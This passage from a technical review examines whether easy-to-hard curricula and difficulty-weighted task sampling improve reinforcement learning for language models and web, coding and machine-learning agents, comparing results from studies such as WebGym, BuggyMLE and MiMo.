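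Their curriculum therefore raises the token limit along with the difficulty. For each stage, they choose the shortest limit at which doubling it would improve performance by no more than a factor of 1.2. On Countdown, the model first trained on puzzles with three and four numbers and a limit of 256 tokens, then on puzzles with seven numbers and a limit of 1,024. This worked better than raising only the limit or using no curriculum. On mathematics, the full recipe raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025. Those gains are relative to the starting model, so they include any improvement that further reinforcement learning alone would have produced.

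This is good evidence for matching the length limit to task difficulty, but weaker support for WebGym's claim. Setlur and colleagues didn't separate the effect of order from that of length, and in their test with a fixed limit, adding harder problems lowered the competition score. They also leave open whether larger models need a curriculum.

### A second stage on hard problems

A developer might also train on a broad pool first and then on hard problems. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of that second stage in *Beyond Accuracy*, as part of a project called SPARKLE. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 40,000 mathematics problems. They then collected the problems the trained model failed in all 20 attempts and removed those with faulty solutions, which left 5,700.

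The second stage used a mix of easy and hard problems, the hard problems alone, or the hard problems with partial solutions. The last version split each written solution into four pieces and included zero to four of them in the prompt. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight attempts per problem.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 46.7 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
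| Then mixed difficulty | 40.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 |
| Then hard problems only | 41.7 | 80.5 | 63.6 |
| Then hard problems with partial solutions | 50.4 | 81.0 | 67.0 |

Without partial solutions, the second stage lowered the average score whether or not it included easy problems. The modest gains that Wang and colleagues attribute to the hard-only stage appeared only on the two easiest benchmarks. The half-point difference between mixed and hard-only training is too small to favour either. With partial solutions, the second stage raised the average by two points over the first stage, but three quarters of that gain came from two competitions with 70 problems in total.

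All three versions put the hard problems last, so we can learn little about the effect of order from comparing them. The comparison does show that training on easier problems first doesn't guarantee that the model can learn from hard ones later. The second-stage problems were selected because they were still too hard for the model after the first stage. Partial solutions helped with these problems, as in *POPE* and QuestA.

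### Random order does as well

The strongest evidence against curricula comes from *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), which used three synthetic tasks whose difficulty could be set exactly. The first is a kind of word problem in which each arithmetic step depends on the previous one ("Alexander has 16 liters more than Matthew"). The second is a word problem in which the model adds up a list of quantities. The third is knights and knaves, a logic puzzle in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth.

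They trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the lower levels of each task and tested them on higher ones. They compared random order with four schedules: one level at a time from easy to hard, one level at a time from hard to easy, a range that starts with the easiest level and widens upward, and a range that starts with the hardest and widens downward. All schedules had the same number of updates. The table shows some of the GRPO results, in percent.

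| Task | Model | Hardest training level, untrained | Highest test levels, untrained | Highest test levels, random order | Highest test levels, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Llama-3.2-1B | 39 | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 75 | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 66 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Adding a list | Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 26 | 10 | 87 | 85 |
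| | Qwen3-0.6B | 77 | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training improved accuracy by up to 77 points, while the order of difficulties changed it by at most two points. No schedule, including the reversed ones, had a consistent advantage across models and tasks. The same was true with PPO and with supervised training on worked solutions.

The mix of difficulties also varied between schedules, because each schedule repeated its last phase. For the dependent-steps problems, which had five training levels, the hardest level made up 20% of the draws in random order and 33% in the easy-to-hard schedule. Across all five schedules, its share ranged from 7% to 41%. The null result therefore covers more than order, since large changes in the mix made no consistent difference either.

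The study by Mordig and colleagues still has limits. It compared final accuracy after a fixed number of updates, so it may have missed a curriculum that sped up learning but led to the same accuracy. It also did not test schedules that adapt to the model's progress. Finally, the increase in difficulty across its problems is unusually smooth, with each level adding one more step or character.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that random order beat an easy-to-hard schedule with three blocks, which in turn beat one with six. They trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on stories about people and objects, then applied GRPO to 220,000 reasoning tasks. They argue that the model forgets part of the previous block after every switch. The schedules helped on harder tasks, but the measure of success covered the whole range of difficulties,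 including levels that a staged run no longer trains on. Each result comes from a single run of a very small model.

### Which comparisons isolate order

The table separates tests that change only the order of difficulties from tests that also change something else. One entry, *REASONING GYM* (2025), started a 3-billion-parameter model on three-letter words and moved it to longer ones whenever its success rate passed 70%. That model learned faster than one trained on all lengths at random, and ended with higher accuracy even on the longest words.

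| Comparison | Total mix | Other changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parashar and colleagues, cosine | Same | None | Better on MATH, inconsistent on puzzles |
| Zhu and colleagues | Same | None | Random order better |
| Mordig and colleagues | Similar for easy-to-hard | None | No consistent difference |
| Parashar and colleagues, Gaussian | Fewer trivial tasks | Best of three settings | Usually better |
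| Setlur and colleagues | Not isolated | Length limit | Curriculum better |
| *REASONING GYM* | Depends on progress | None | Curriculum better |

None of the three comparisons that kept the task mix the same or similar found a consistent advantage for easy-to-hard order. The clearer gains come from runs that also changed the mix or the length limit. This suggests that those other changes caused some of the gains attributed to order, though with so few studies, the choice of tasks could also explain the pattern. *AdaCuRL* (2025) also reports higher rewards than with shuffled data, but its method changes the reference model that limits how far training may drift, so the result doesn't show whether order caused the gain.

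Random order may do well because the model still learns the tasks in a mixed pool partly in order of difficulty, as in the implicit curriculum described earlier. An explicit curriculum would then save the early rollouts that are wasted on hard tasks, but it need not change the final result. If the model can't solve half of the pool at the start, half of the early rollouts are wasted. This explanation fits the equal final scores in Mordig and colleagues' experiments and the faster learning in *REASONING GYM*, but not the higher final accuracy in *REASONING GYM*.

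Order may matter only when the hard tasks start out unsolved. In the experiments of Parashar and colleagues, order had the largest effects on Blocksworld and Countdown, where the untrained models solved at most 1% of hard tasks. The effects on MATH were small for both Qwen models, which already solved 18% and 33% of the hard problems. Most of the training levels used by Mordig and colleagues were also partly solved from the start. The main exception is Llama-3.2-1B on adding lists, which began at 4% on the hardest training level and reached 94% in either order, though some of its early failures may have been formatting errors. So a low starting pass rate doesn't make a curriculum necessary if the pool also contains the levels in between.

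A developer also can't choose an order from a model's starting accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B both started at 1% on hard Blocksworld tasks, but after training on the same cosine schedule, one scored zero and the other 52%. Random order avoided both collapses on the puzzles, so it is the safer default for a developer who can do only one training run.

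## Experiments on web, coding and machine-learning agents

In most of the experiments so far, a rollout was a single piece of text that a program could check almost at once, but an agent's rollout takes much longer. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents find and fix bugs in machine-learning code, and one attempt could take up to 80 turns and eight hours. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to repair general software. Collecting and checking the model's attempts took 7.8 hours of each 15-hour round of training, while updating the model took 1.7 hours. Because training takes this long, agent studies seldom repeat a run.

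Long rollouts also make fair comparisons difficult. Harder tasks usually take an agent more steps, so two runs with the same number of rollouts can use very different amounts of compute. Developers also cap the number of steps, and this cap, like the token limits in *e3*, helps determine which tasks are hard.

The environment can also change. Websites blocked the WebGym agent more often as training went on, so Bai and colleagues kept a list of sites to avoid. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* that a software update, a different operating system or a lower screen resolution could cut an agent's success rate by up to half. A sampler that favours low pass rates can't distinguish hard tasks from tasks on blocked websites, so it would keep drawing both.

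Rewards are also less reliable, especially on hard tasks. Bai and colleagues compared WebGym's judge model with human ratings on 80 rollouts, only about 20 of them from hard tasks. They found that checklists made the judge more precise but sometimes too strict. If a judge wrongly rejected 3% of the facts an agent got right, a perfect rollout would fail 9% of the time on a task with three facts and 24% of the time on a task with nine, because every fact must pass.

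### WebGym's comparison of task mixes

GPT-4o wrote the checklists that set WebGym's difficulty labels. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads text and screenshots, and tested it on 1,167 tasks, each from a different website that was not in the training pool. Before training, the model solved 26.2% of these tasks.

The first runs used the ratio 2:5:3 for easy, medium and hard tasks, with limits of 15, 30 and 45 steps. Bai and colleagues used this mix while choosing other parts of the method. A prompt that has the agent keep notes between steps raised the best score from 31.5% to 34.5%. Updating only on steps that changed the screen raised it from 33.0% to 34.5%. The researchers then compared this mix with three others.

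| Training tasks | Easy : medium : hard | Step limits | Best success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased toward hard, half of the subject areas | 2:5:3 | 15, 30, 45 | 31.0 |
| Biased toward hard | 2:5:3 | 15, 30, 45 | 34.5 |
| Medium only | 0:1:0 | 15, 30, 45 | 35.0 |
| Easy only | 1:0:0 | 15, 30, 45 | 36.9 |
| Uniform sampling | about 25:5:1 | 15, 30, 45 | 38.2 |
| Uniform sampling, shorter limits | about 25:5:1 | 10, 20, 30 | 42.9 |

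On the full pool, the mix biased toward hard tasks scored lowest. Easy-only training scored 2.4 points higher than that mix, and uniform sampling scored 3.7 points higher than it. The final agent, which scored 42.9%, used uniform sampling with shorter step limits.

These results contradict the first part of WebGym's starting claim, since biasing sampling toward hard tasks did worse than no bias. They give more support to the condition about easy tasks, since the two runs with mostly easy tasks scored highest. But the medium-only run matched the hard-biased one, so an agent can learn without tasks labelled easy. Bai and colleagues did not test training on hard tasks alone.

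The differences between mixes are only moderately reliable. Each score is the highest that a run reached on the test tasks, and only the hard-biased mix was run twice. Bai and colleagues averaged its two curves before taking the highest point, which tends to give a lower score than taking the peak of a single curve. With 1,167 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 1.3-point gap between easy-only training and uniform sampling could easily be due to chance, but the 3.7-point gap between uniform sampling and the hard-biased mix is less likely to be.

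Bai and colleagues show the results for each test level only as curves, without exact numbers. Easy-only training outperformed the hard-biased mix by the most on easy test tasks and by much less on medium and hard ones. Uniform sampling did significantly better than easy-only training on medium tasks, but the two were about equal on hard ones. Only about 3% of the tasks drawn in uniform sampling are hard, which may be too few to affect performance on hard test tasks.

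### Why the bias toward hard tasks did worse

The success rate of the hard-biased run began to fall after roughly 36,000 to 42,000 rollouts. Bai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and suggest that the agent had seen the same hard tasks too often. They argue that training on easy tasks should carry over better to unfamiliar sites, because easy tasks are far more numerous and cover many websites. They contrast this with mathematics, where people can write very hard problems in every area.

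Repetition alone seems too weak an explanation. The pool's proportions imply about 9,400 hard tasks. If each draw gives one rollout, the hard-biased run would have drawn each hard task only 1.1 times on average by 36,000 rollouts. About 79% of its rollouts would have been on tasks new to the model, compared with 94% under uniform sampling.

A narrower range of websites and subjects is a more plausible explanation. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas but kept the 2:5:3 ratio, the best score fell by 3.5 points. However, they don't report how many websites each difficulty level covers. Half of the pool comes from 20 websites, so uniform sampling is less varied than one would expect from the number of tasks.

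The update rule may also have contributed. WebGym trains only on successful rollouts, so a task mix with a lower success rate gives the model fewer examples for the same number of attempts. Bai and colleagues mention that a better training objective might solve the overfitting. The result might differ with GRPO, which also learns from failures.

If anything, the comparison favors hard tasks, because it counts rollouts and ignores their length. The original step limits allowed an average of 31.5 steps per rollout under the hard-biased mix and 18.4 under uniform sampling. At equal compute, the hard-biased run would probably have fallen further behind.

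Shortening the limits made a larger difference than changing the mix of tasks. It raised the best score under uniform sampling by 4.7 points and substantially improved performance on hard test tasks. Bai and colleagues suggest that a tight limit keeps the agent from learning to explore at length and unproductively before it succeeds.

In *e3*, by contrast, a short limit trained models to stop too early on hard problems. The update rules could explain the difference. In *e3*, a failed attempt lowers the probability of what the model wrote, so cutting off a promising attempt makes similar attempts less likely. In WebGym, a failed attempt has no effect on the model, so a shorter limit only removes slow successes from the training data. Bai and colleagues did not try the shorter limits with the hard-biased mix.

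### The research behind WebGym's premise

Bai and colleagues write that the strong result for easy-only training differs from typical findings in language-model reasoning. But easy-only training also did best in *e3*, one of the two works they cite for their premise, as long as the length limit was fixed.

In the other work, *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong and colleagues gave hard mathematics problems more rollouts. Before training, they removed every problem that the base model solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts or in none. They removed the easy ones because earlier work had found that overly simple problems can lower performance. The experiments therefore began without easy problems and can't show that a run needs them.

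The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Rollouts per problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 for every problem | 45.3 |
| 8 for every problem | 46.1 |
| 16 for every problem | 47.3 |
| About 8 on average, more for low estimated pass rates | 46.5 |
| Up to 32, stopping after enough successes | 46.1 |
| Up to 32, stopping after enough successes and enough failures | 47.6 |

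The fairest test of favouring hard problems is to compare the fourth row with the second, because those two methods used about the same number of rollouts. Favouring hard problems gained 0.4 points. The last method did better, but it also keeps sampling problems that the model nearly always solves until it finds enough failures. After about 300 training steps, the number of rollouts it needed began to rise again because failures had become rare.

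That method matched GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem while using roughly eight to ten. Its training steps still took 2.8 times as long as those of GRPO with four rollouts, partly because each round had to wait for the slowest answer. These results support sampling more answers when a problem has so far produced only successes or only failures, but they provide little evidence about how often an agent should practise hard tasks.

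### Repairing machine-learning code

BuggyMLE makes difficulty easier to control. A language model inserts bugs into a working machine-learning repository (a project's full set of code files). In one case, it shifted the labels by one position, so the program still looked accurate on its own validation data but failed the real test. A second agent gets the faulty code and a command line, but no description of the bugs.

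Wu and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate successful repairs, mostly by stronger models, and then trained it with GRPO. They measured the difficulty of training tasks in hunks, which are continuous blocks of changed lines. Easy tasks have 1 to 5 hunks, medium tasks 10 to 12, and hard tasks 30 to 34. In the GRPO stage, tasks at every level came from the same 40 repositories to keep the subject matter constant, a control that WebGym's comparison lacks.

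The test uses 22 other repositories, each with 1, 5, 10 or 23 to 60 bugs. A repair counts as full if the code regains at least 99% of its original performance, still runs the parts that had bugs, and a judge model confirms that every bug is fixed. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a full repair and, in the last column, the percentage of individual bugs fixed on the ten-bug tasks.

| Training | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs | Bugs fixed, 10-bug tasks |
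|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Imitation only, all difficulties | 50.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Easy only | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.8 |
| Hard only | 22.7 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 66.8 |
| All difficulties | 72.7 | 22.7 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 80.9 |

The agent trained on all difficulties did best on each of the first three tiers. Its largest advantage over the hard-only agent was on one-bug tasks, where it repaired 16 of 22 repositories and the hard-only agent repaired five. On ten-bug tasks, it repaired four repositories and the hard-only agent repaired two. With one attempt per repository, such a small difference could easily be chance. The share of individual bugs fixed is better evidence because it covers 220 bugs, although bugs in the same repository are not independent.

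Wu and colleagues conclude that training only on easy tasks doesn't generalize to harder ones. The zeros in the table exaggerate this failure, because a repair counts only if the agent fixes every bug. An agent that fixed each bug independently with a probability of 0.37 would repair all ten about once in 20,000 attempts, while one with a probability of 0.81 would do so 12% of the time. On ten-bug tasks, the easy-only agent fixed more than twice as many bugs as the untrained model, but on five-bug tasks it fixed 31.8% of the bugs, compared with 29.1% for the untrained model.

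### How much training each agent had

The three agents did not have the same amount of training. Each step of reinforcement learning used 80 rollouts.

| | Easy only | Hard only | All difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to imitate | 936 | 628 | 3,135 |
| Imitation steps | 468 | 158 | 785 |
| Reinforcement learning steps | 150 | 400 | 316 |
| Reinforcement learning rollouts | 12,000 | 32,000 | 25,280 |

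The all-difficulties agent imitated five times as many repairs as the hard-only agent and more than three times as many as the easy-only one. Some of its advantage may come from this extra imitation before reinforcement learning. It also had about twice as many rollouts as the easy-only agent. The hard-only agent had the most rollouts, so its poor result on one-bug tasks is unlikely to come from too little reinforcement learning.

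The cleanest comparison is between the all-difficulties agent before and after reinforcement learning, because both versions had the same imitation stage. Full repairs rose from 11 to 16 on one-bug tasks, from 1 to 5 on five-bug tasks, and from 0 to 4 on ten-bug tasks. This shows that reinforcement learning on the three levels helped, but not which levels contributed to the gains.

The experiment also doesn't test a bias toward hard tasks. The all-difficulties agent spent 144 steps on easy tasks, then 100 on medium tasks and 72 on hard ones, so easy tasks supplied 46% of its rollouts. Hard tasks have longer rollouts, so their share of the compute may have been larger than their share of the rollouts. Wu and colleagues did not compare this easy-to-hard order with a shuffled run, so the benefit could come from the mix of difficulties alone.

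### Partial credit and learning when to stop

Training on tasks with more than 30 changes would be almost impossible if the agent earned a reward only for a full repair. Wu and colleagues instead used partial credit for the hard tasks:

reward = 0.5 × (share of lost performance recovered) + 0.5 × (share of bugs fixed)

An agent that recovers 40% of the lost performance and fixes a quarter of the bugs gets a reward of 0.325. Because partial repairs earn some reward, rollouts on the same task usually earn different rewards, and GRPO can learn from them even if none is a full repair. Hard-only training in this study is therefore very different from training on mathematics problems that a model never solves, which give it no reward signal.

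The two agents trained on a single level also failed in different ways. The hard-only agent fixed the bug in 13 of the 22 one-bug tasks but achieved only five full repairs. In 12 of the 22 attempts, it kept going until it ran out of time. Wu and colleagues attribute its weak result to the difference between training and test tasks. Practice on code with dozens of faults may have taught the agent to keep editing after it had fixed the only bug.

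The easy-only agent tended to stop too soon. On both five-bug and ten-bug tasks, it ended 17 of 22 attempts by replying without using a tool, which ends the episode. An agent has to judge how long a task will take as well as how to do it, and training on a single difficulty level may teach it a fixed habit of when to stop. The theories of mixed groups and gradients leave out this reason to mix difficulties.

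Wu and colleagues lowered the turn limit from 80 to 60 during the hard stage of the all-difficulties run. Under the 80-turn limit, attempts averaged 67 turns and 42% reached the limit. Over the ten training steps after the change, the share that reached the limit rose to 81%, and rewards fell briefly. The agent then adapted, and by the end of the run attempts averaged 45 turns and 19% reached the limit.

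### Effects on other coding tasks

The larger tests outside BuggyMLE give firmer evidence for mixing tasks of different difficulty. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real issues from software projects, and LiveCodeBench v6 contains 1,055 programming problems that the model answers without tools.

| Training | SWE-bench Lite (%) | LiveCodeBench v6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 69.3 |
| Imitation only, all difficulties | 18.3 | 61.3 |
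| Easy only | 17.0 | 68.3 |
| Hard only | 22.0 | 69.8 |
| All difficulties | 33.0 | 71.3 |

Imitation made the model worse at both, which looks like forgetting caused by training on a narrow kind of task. Reinforcement learning on all difficulties more than reversed the decline. On SWE-bench Lite, the agent trained on all difficulties resolved 33 more issues than the hard-only agent, too large a difference to be explained by which issues happened to be chosen. The unequal amounts of training affect this comparison too.

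The results also depend on when each run is stopped. For each agent, Wu and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on held-out tasks of the same difficulty as the agent's training tasks. With more training, all three agents eventually got worse on those held-out tasks, and the hard-only agent's score dropped sharply after 400 steps.

### Rewarding a model for writing hard tasks

In Socratic-SWE, one model both creates bugs in real repositories and learns to fix them. Xiao and colleagues reward the model for creating useful tasks instead of sampling tasks from a fixed pool. This let them test whether difficulty is a good measure of usefulness.

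One version of the reward is the failure rate, 1 − *p*, and two others peak at a pass rate of one half. The last row in the table below combines the paper's preferred reward with a preference for medium tasks. All versions used three rounds of 12,000 tasks. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Reward for creating a task | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.6 |
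| Hardness, 1 − *p* | 47.4 |
| Uncertainty, 1 − 2\|*p* − 0.5\| | 48.2 |
| Variance of results, highest at *p* = 0.5 | 48.8 |
| Similarity to useful updates | 50.4 |
| Similarity and medium difficulty | 50.6 |

The preferred reward is the cosine of the angle between the update that the new task would produce in the model and the average update from 100 trusted tasks that the model doesn't train on. It estimates whether practice on the new task would help with others, which a pass rate can't measure.

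Rewarding hardness gave the smallest improvement, but the trained agent still resolved 4.8 percentage points more issues than the untrained one. The hardness reward trails the better of the two medium-difficulty rewards by seven issues out of 500, which is well within the noise. It trails the preferred reward by 15 issues, but that comparison is uneven because the preferred reward uses information from 100 extra tasks. With only 20 extra tasks, the preferred reward's score fell from 50.4% to 49.2%.

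Xiao and colleagues say the result for hardness was weak because nearly impossible tasks give the model no reward signal. This can be only part of the reason, because their agent earns partial credit for fixing some of the failing tests and for not breaking others. They also suggest that many tasks are hard for irrelevant reasons. When they inspected tasks chosen for variance, they found that many depended on obscure details of a software library. On these, the agent sometimes got lucky but learned nothing it could use elsewhere. Tasks chosen with the similarity reward more often involved common faults, such as a loop that ends one step too early.

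### Aiming for tasks of medium difficulty

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) studied a sampler that favours partly mastered tasks. It weights each task by how close the agent's average reward is to a chosen target, and a temperature controls how sharply the weights fall off on either side of the target.

Vattikonda and colleagues trained agents based on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, first by having them imitate a 70-billion-parameter model and then with GRPO. They tested the agents on two sets of browser tasks. One has 30 tasks that take two to five steps when done well, and the other has 33 office tasks that take three to ten. The researchers tried 1,370 combinations of ten settings.

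The large number of runs let the researchers compare samplers without fixing every other setting. They repeatedly drew random samples from the completed runs and recorded which value of a setting the best run in each sample had used, correcting for values they had tried more often. This avoids comparing two samplers at a learning rate that suits only one of them. However, because only the best run in each sample counts, a sampler with erratic results can win more often than one with a better average.

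Vattikonda and colleagues found that the curriculum helped most when the agent had done little imitation, and could hurt performance after more. This fits the idea that easy tasks matter most when a model has few successes, since imitation can provide those first successes instead. Once the agent solves most tasks some of the time, a sampler that concentrates on a narrow range may only reduce the variety of its practice. They recommend starting reinforcement learning early, but after some imitation. On the shorter tasks, combining the two in this way matched the best result of pure imitation with 55% of the compute.

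Xue and colleagues keep tasks near medium difficulty by writing new ones. Their agent works in desktop programs such as LibreOffice and an astronomy simulator. After each round of training, it attempts every task several times, and a generator sorts the tasks by pass rate:

- For easy tasks, it writes harder versions with more steps or extra skills.
- For medium tasks, it writes new ones that need the same skills in a different setting.
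- For hard tasks, it writes smaller tasks that each practise part of the original.

The smaller tasks resemble WebGym's cut-down ones, but the agent's own results determine which tasks to simplify. People judged 94% of 144 generated tasks to be valid.

Success rates rose by 3 to 29 percentage points across six programs, without severe forgetting in programs the agent was not training on. Xue and colleagues suggest that forgetting was limited partly because training substantially changed only about 20% of the model's parameters. Because the gains are measured against the agent before training, they include the effects of reinforcement learning and of exploring each program beforehand, as well as any benefit from adjusting difficulty.

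### What can explain the disagreement over easy tasks

Training only on easy tasks worked well in WebGym and badly in BuggyMLE, but the easy tasks in the two studies differed in how much variety they added. WebGym's easy tasks gave the agent many more websites to practise on, and the test used only unfamiliar websites. BuggyMLE's easy tasks came from the same repositories as its hard ones, so they added no variety.

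The gap between easy and hard tasks is also larger in BuggyMLE than in WebGym. A hard WebGym task takes on average about one and a half times as many steps as an easy one, and both involve similar clicking and searching. In BuggyMLE, the number of bugs goes from one to ten or more, and the repair fails if a single bug remains. An agent that has practised only short repairs therefore has more to learn before it can finish a long one.

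These studies support training agents on a range of difficulties. Uniform sampling did better than easy-only training on WebGym's medium tasks, and the agent trained on all difficulties had the best results in BuggyMLE. The studies offer much less guidance on how much of each difficulty to include. Only WebGym compared a bias toward hard tasks with uniform sampling from the same pool. It used one model, a single uniform run at the original step limits, and an update rule that ignores failures. Its difficulty labels also stayed fixed while the agent improved, so the result doesn't establish how a sampler based on current pass rates would perform.

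## What reports of large training runs show

Language-model developers often describe their sampling rules in technical reports. Most of these reports cover one final run in which the developers changed many things at once, so they seldom show the effect of the sampling rule alone. Some developers deliberately keep easy tasks that the model already solves, while others remove them.

### Longer tasks late in training

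Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained the coding agent Composer 2 in a close copy of its own product. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor sampled harder tasks more often in the later stages of training. It judged difficulty by simple measures, such as the number of turns in a rollout and the number of thinking tokens. Of the practices in this section, this is the closest to WebGym's claim, because training starts with a broader mix of tasks and shifts toward hard ones later.

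Like WebGym's difficulty labels, the numbers of turns and tokens reflect the length of the work more than the chance of success. But both can be counted in every rollout without extra work, and they also work for tasks without a simple pass or fail. Composer 2's rewards, for example, cover coding style and communication as well as correctness.

Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so its bias toward hard tasks can't make the model repeat a small set of them. Bai and colleagues attributed the decline of their hard-biased run to such repetition. Never reusing a prompt requires a very large supply of tasks.

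Easy tasks may also have a second use in this run. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort from the reward:

*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)]

Here *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns of a rollout, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5 (values chosen for illustration), the first three units of effort lower the reward by 2 points, and so does going from 8 units to 15. Wasted effort therefore lowers the reward more on short tasks. If all rollouts on an easy task succeed but some take longer, their rewards differ, and the model can still learn from the task to work efficiently. Cursor's researchers don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, because this would greatly magnify small differences in behaviour between equally correct rollouts.

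On held-out tasks, both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose throughout training. A bias toward hard tasks might have contributed to the rise in the best score, since it tends to favour pass@k. Cursor's researchers present the result as evidence about reinforcement learning in general and don't compare it with results from an unbiased run.

### MiMo's pool of solved problems

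*MiMo* (2025), a report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 mathematics problems and 30,000 programming problems. Before training, the team removed mathematics problems that an earlier version of the model solved in more than 90% of 16 attempts, and programming problems that it solved in all 16. Most of the problems later counted as easy had therefore become easy during training.

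The team used dynamic sampling, which replaces zero-variance groups (those whose rollouts all receive the same reward). As the model improved, it reached a 100% pass rate on more problems, so filling a batch took more rollouts. Deleting these problems would have avoided the extra rollouts, but in preliminary studies it made updates much less stable. The team instead moved the solved problems to a separate pool, which it sampled 10% of the time.

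Suppose that the model always solves 40% of the problems and has mixed results on the rest. With uniform sampling, it takes about 853 groups to collect 512 useful ones. Limiting the solved problems to 10% of draws reduces this to about 569, and deleting them would reduce it to 512. Keeping them at 10% therefore requires about 11% more rollouts than deleting them.

If the filter treats problems drawn from the pool like any others, a problem that the model still solves every time has no effect on the update. But if the model fails one of the eight attempts in a group, GRPO gives the failure an advantage of −2.65 and each success +0.38, so the update pushes strongly against the mistake. Deleting the problem would remove this correction, and the model could get worse at it without any training signal.

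That is one plausible reason for the instability, and it resembles the collapse on dropped tasks in the robot experiments. Another is that a batch without solved problems contains more problems that the model rarely solves, and those rare successes have large, noisy advantages. Xiaomi's team doesn't explain the cause and publishes no scores or training curves for the comparison. Its finding supports keeping solved problems in the run, but doesn't show how large the effect was or whether 10% works better than 2% or 30%.

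For difficult programming problems, the team added partial credit, as in BuggyMLE. They ran several models on each problem, grouped its test cases by how often the models passed them, and assigned points to each group. In a strict version, a program earned a group's points only if it also passed every easier group. In a softer version, it earned a share of the points for each test it passed.

### Removing easy tasks from the pool

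The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes an agent that learns to operate apps on hundreds of real phones. After each round of reinforcement learning, the current model tries every task in the pool several times. Vivo keeps the tasks with mixed results and removes those the model always solves, because its researchers consider the solved tasks to have no learning signal left.

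vivo's developers also remove tasks that the model always fails, but they send the failed rollouts to a repair process. If one step was wrong, a stronger model rewrites that step. If the task was too ambitious, the stronger model writes an easier request that fits the part the agent completed. In one example, the agent compared headphone prices in two shopping apps but could not check out because the phone had no payment method. The new request covers only the comparison. The developers use the repaired examples for imitation learning, so they too turn hard tasks into easier ones, but not for reinforcement learning.

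Vivo's reward casts some doubt on the reason for removing solved tasks:

reward = 0.5 × (subgoals reached / subgoals needed) + 0.5 × (subgoals needed / steps taken)

On a task with six subgoals, a complete solution in eight steps earns 0.875, and one in twelve steps earns 0.75. Even when every rollout in a group succeeds, the rewards can therefore still distinguish shorter solutions from longer ones. Removing the task loses this information, although it frees phones for tasks that the agent can't yet do reliably.

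A task removed from reinforcement learning can still supply examples for later training, because its verified successful rollouts stay in a separate pool for imitation. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model may also limit forgetting. MiMo's training had no such penalty, which might be one reason removing solved tasks caused more trouble there.

*OriGent* (Cui, Zhou and Zhuo, 2026) removed easy tasks before training an agent to repair code for computer hardware. The tasks came from past changes to public projects. A 27-billion-parameter model made up to four attempts at each of 8,199 candidate tasks. The researchers kept the 649 tasks that it solved once, the 809 that it solved twice, and 705 that it never solved but a stronger model did.

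The surviving tasks were not hard for the agent in training, which was a different model that had already imitated thousands of successful repairs. On tasks it saw in all three passes through the data, its average pass rate rose from 65.7% to 69.2%. In a typical update, the trainer discarded 21 groups in which all eight rollouts succeeded and only five in which all eight failed. Judged by the agent's pass rate at the time, most of the tasks were medium or easy. *OriGent* is therefore weak evidence for training without easy tasks, even though its selection rule excludes them.

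### What happened to retired tasks in Arctic-SWE

Few developers check what a model can still do after a task leaves the pool. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Arctic-SWE*, with agents that fix bugs in Python projects. Their first large run trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,606 tasks, with eight rollouts per task. They retired a task the first time all eight rollouts solved it, or after all eight failed on three consecutive visits.

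Early in training, about half of all rollouts fell in zero-variance groups, with 35.0% in groups where every rollout failed and 16.6% in groups where every rollout succeeded. Retirement saved many rollouts in a closely related run, where the combined share fell from 49.4% over the first 100 updates to 19.6% over updates 401 to 500.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether retiring the hardest tasks makes a difference. The average score on SWE-bench Verified over ten checkpoints was 53.2% when they retired both solved tasks and tasks the model repeatedly failed, and 53.9% when they retired only solved tasks. They treat differences below about two points as noise, so retiring the hardest tasks had no measurable effect. They did not run a comparison in which solved tasks stay in the pool.

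Their next run used 7,500 tasks from three sources and retired only solved ones. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% after 250 steps, then fell by 8.6 points over the next 200. To find out whether the model had forgotten the retired tasks, Liu and colleagues took 300 tasks from each source, all retired by step 350. They tested the model on these tasks at steps 350 and 500, with four attempts per task each time, and repeated the test with a 9-billion-parameter model trained under the same rule. The table shows average rewards.

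| Source of retired tasks | 4B, step 350 | 4B, step 500 | 9B, step 350 | 9B, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
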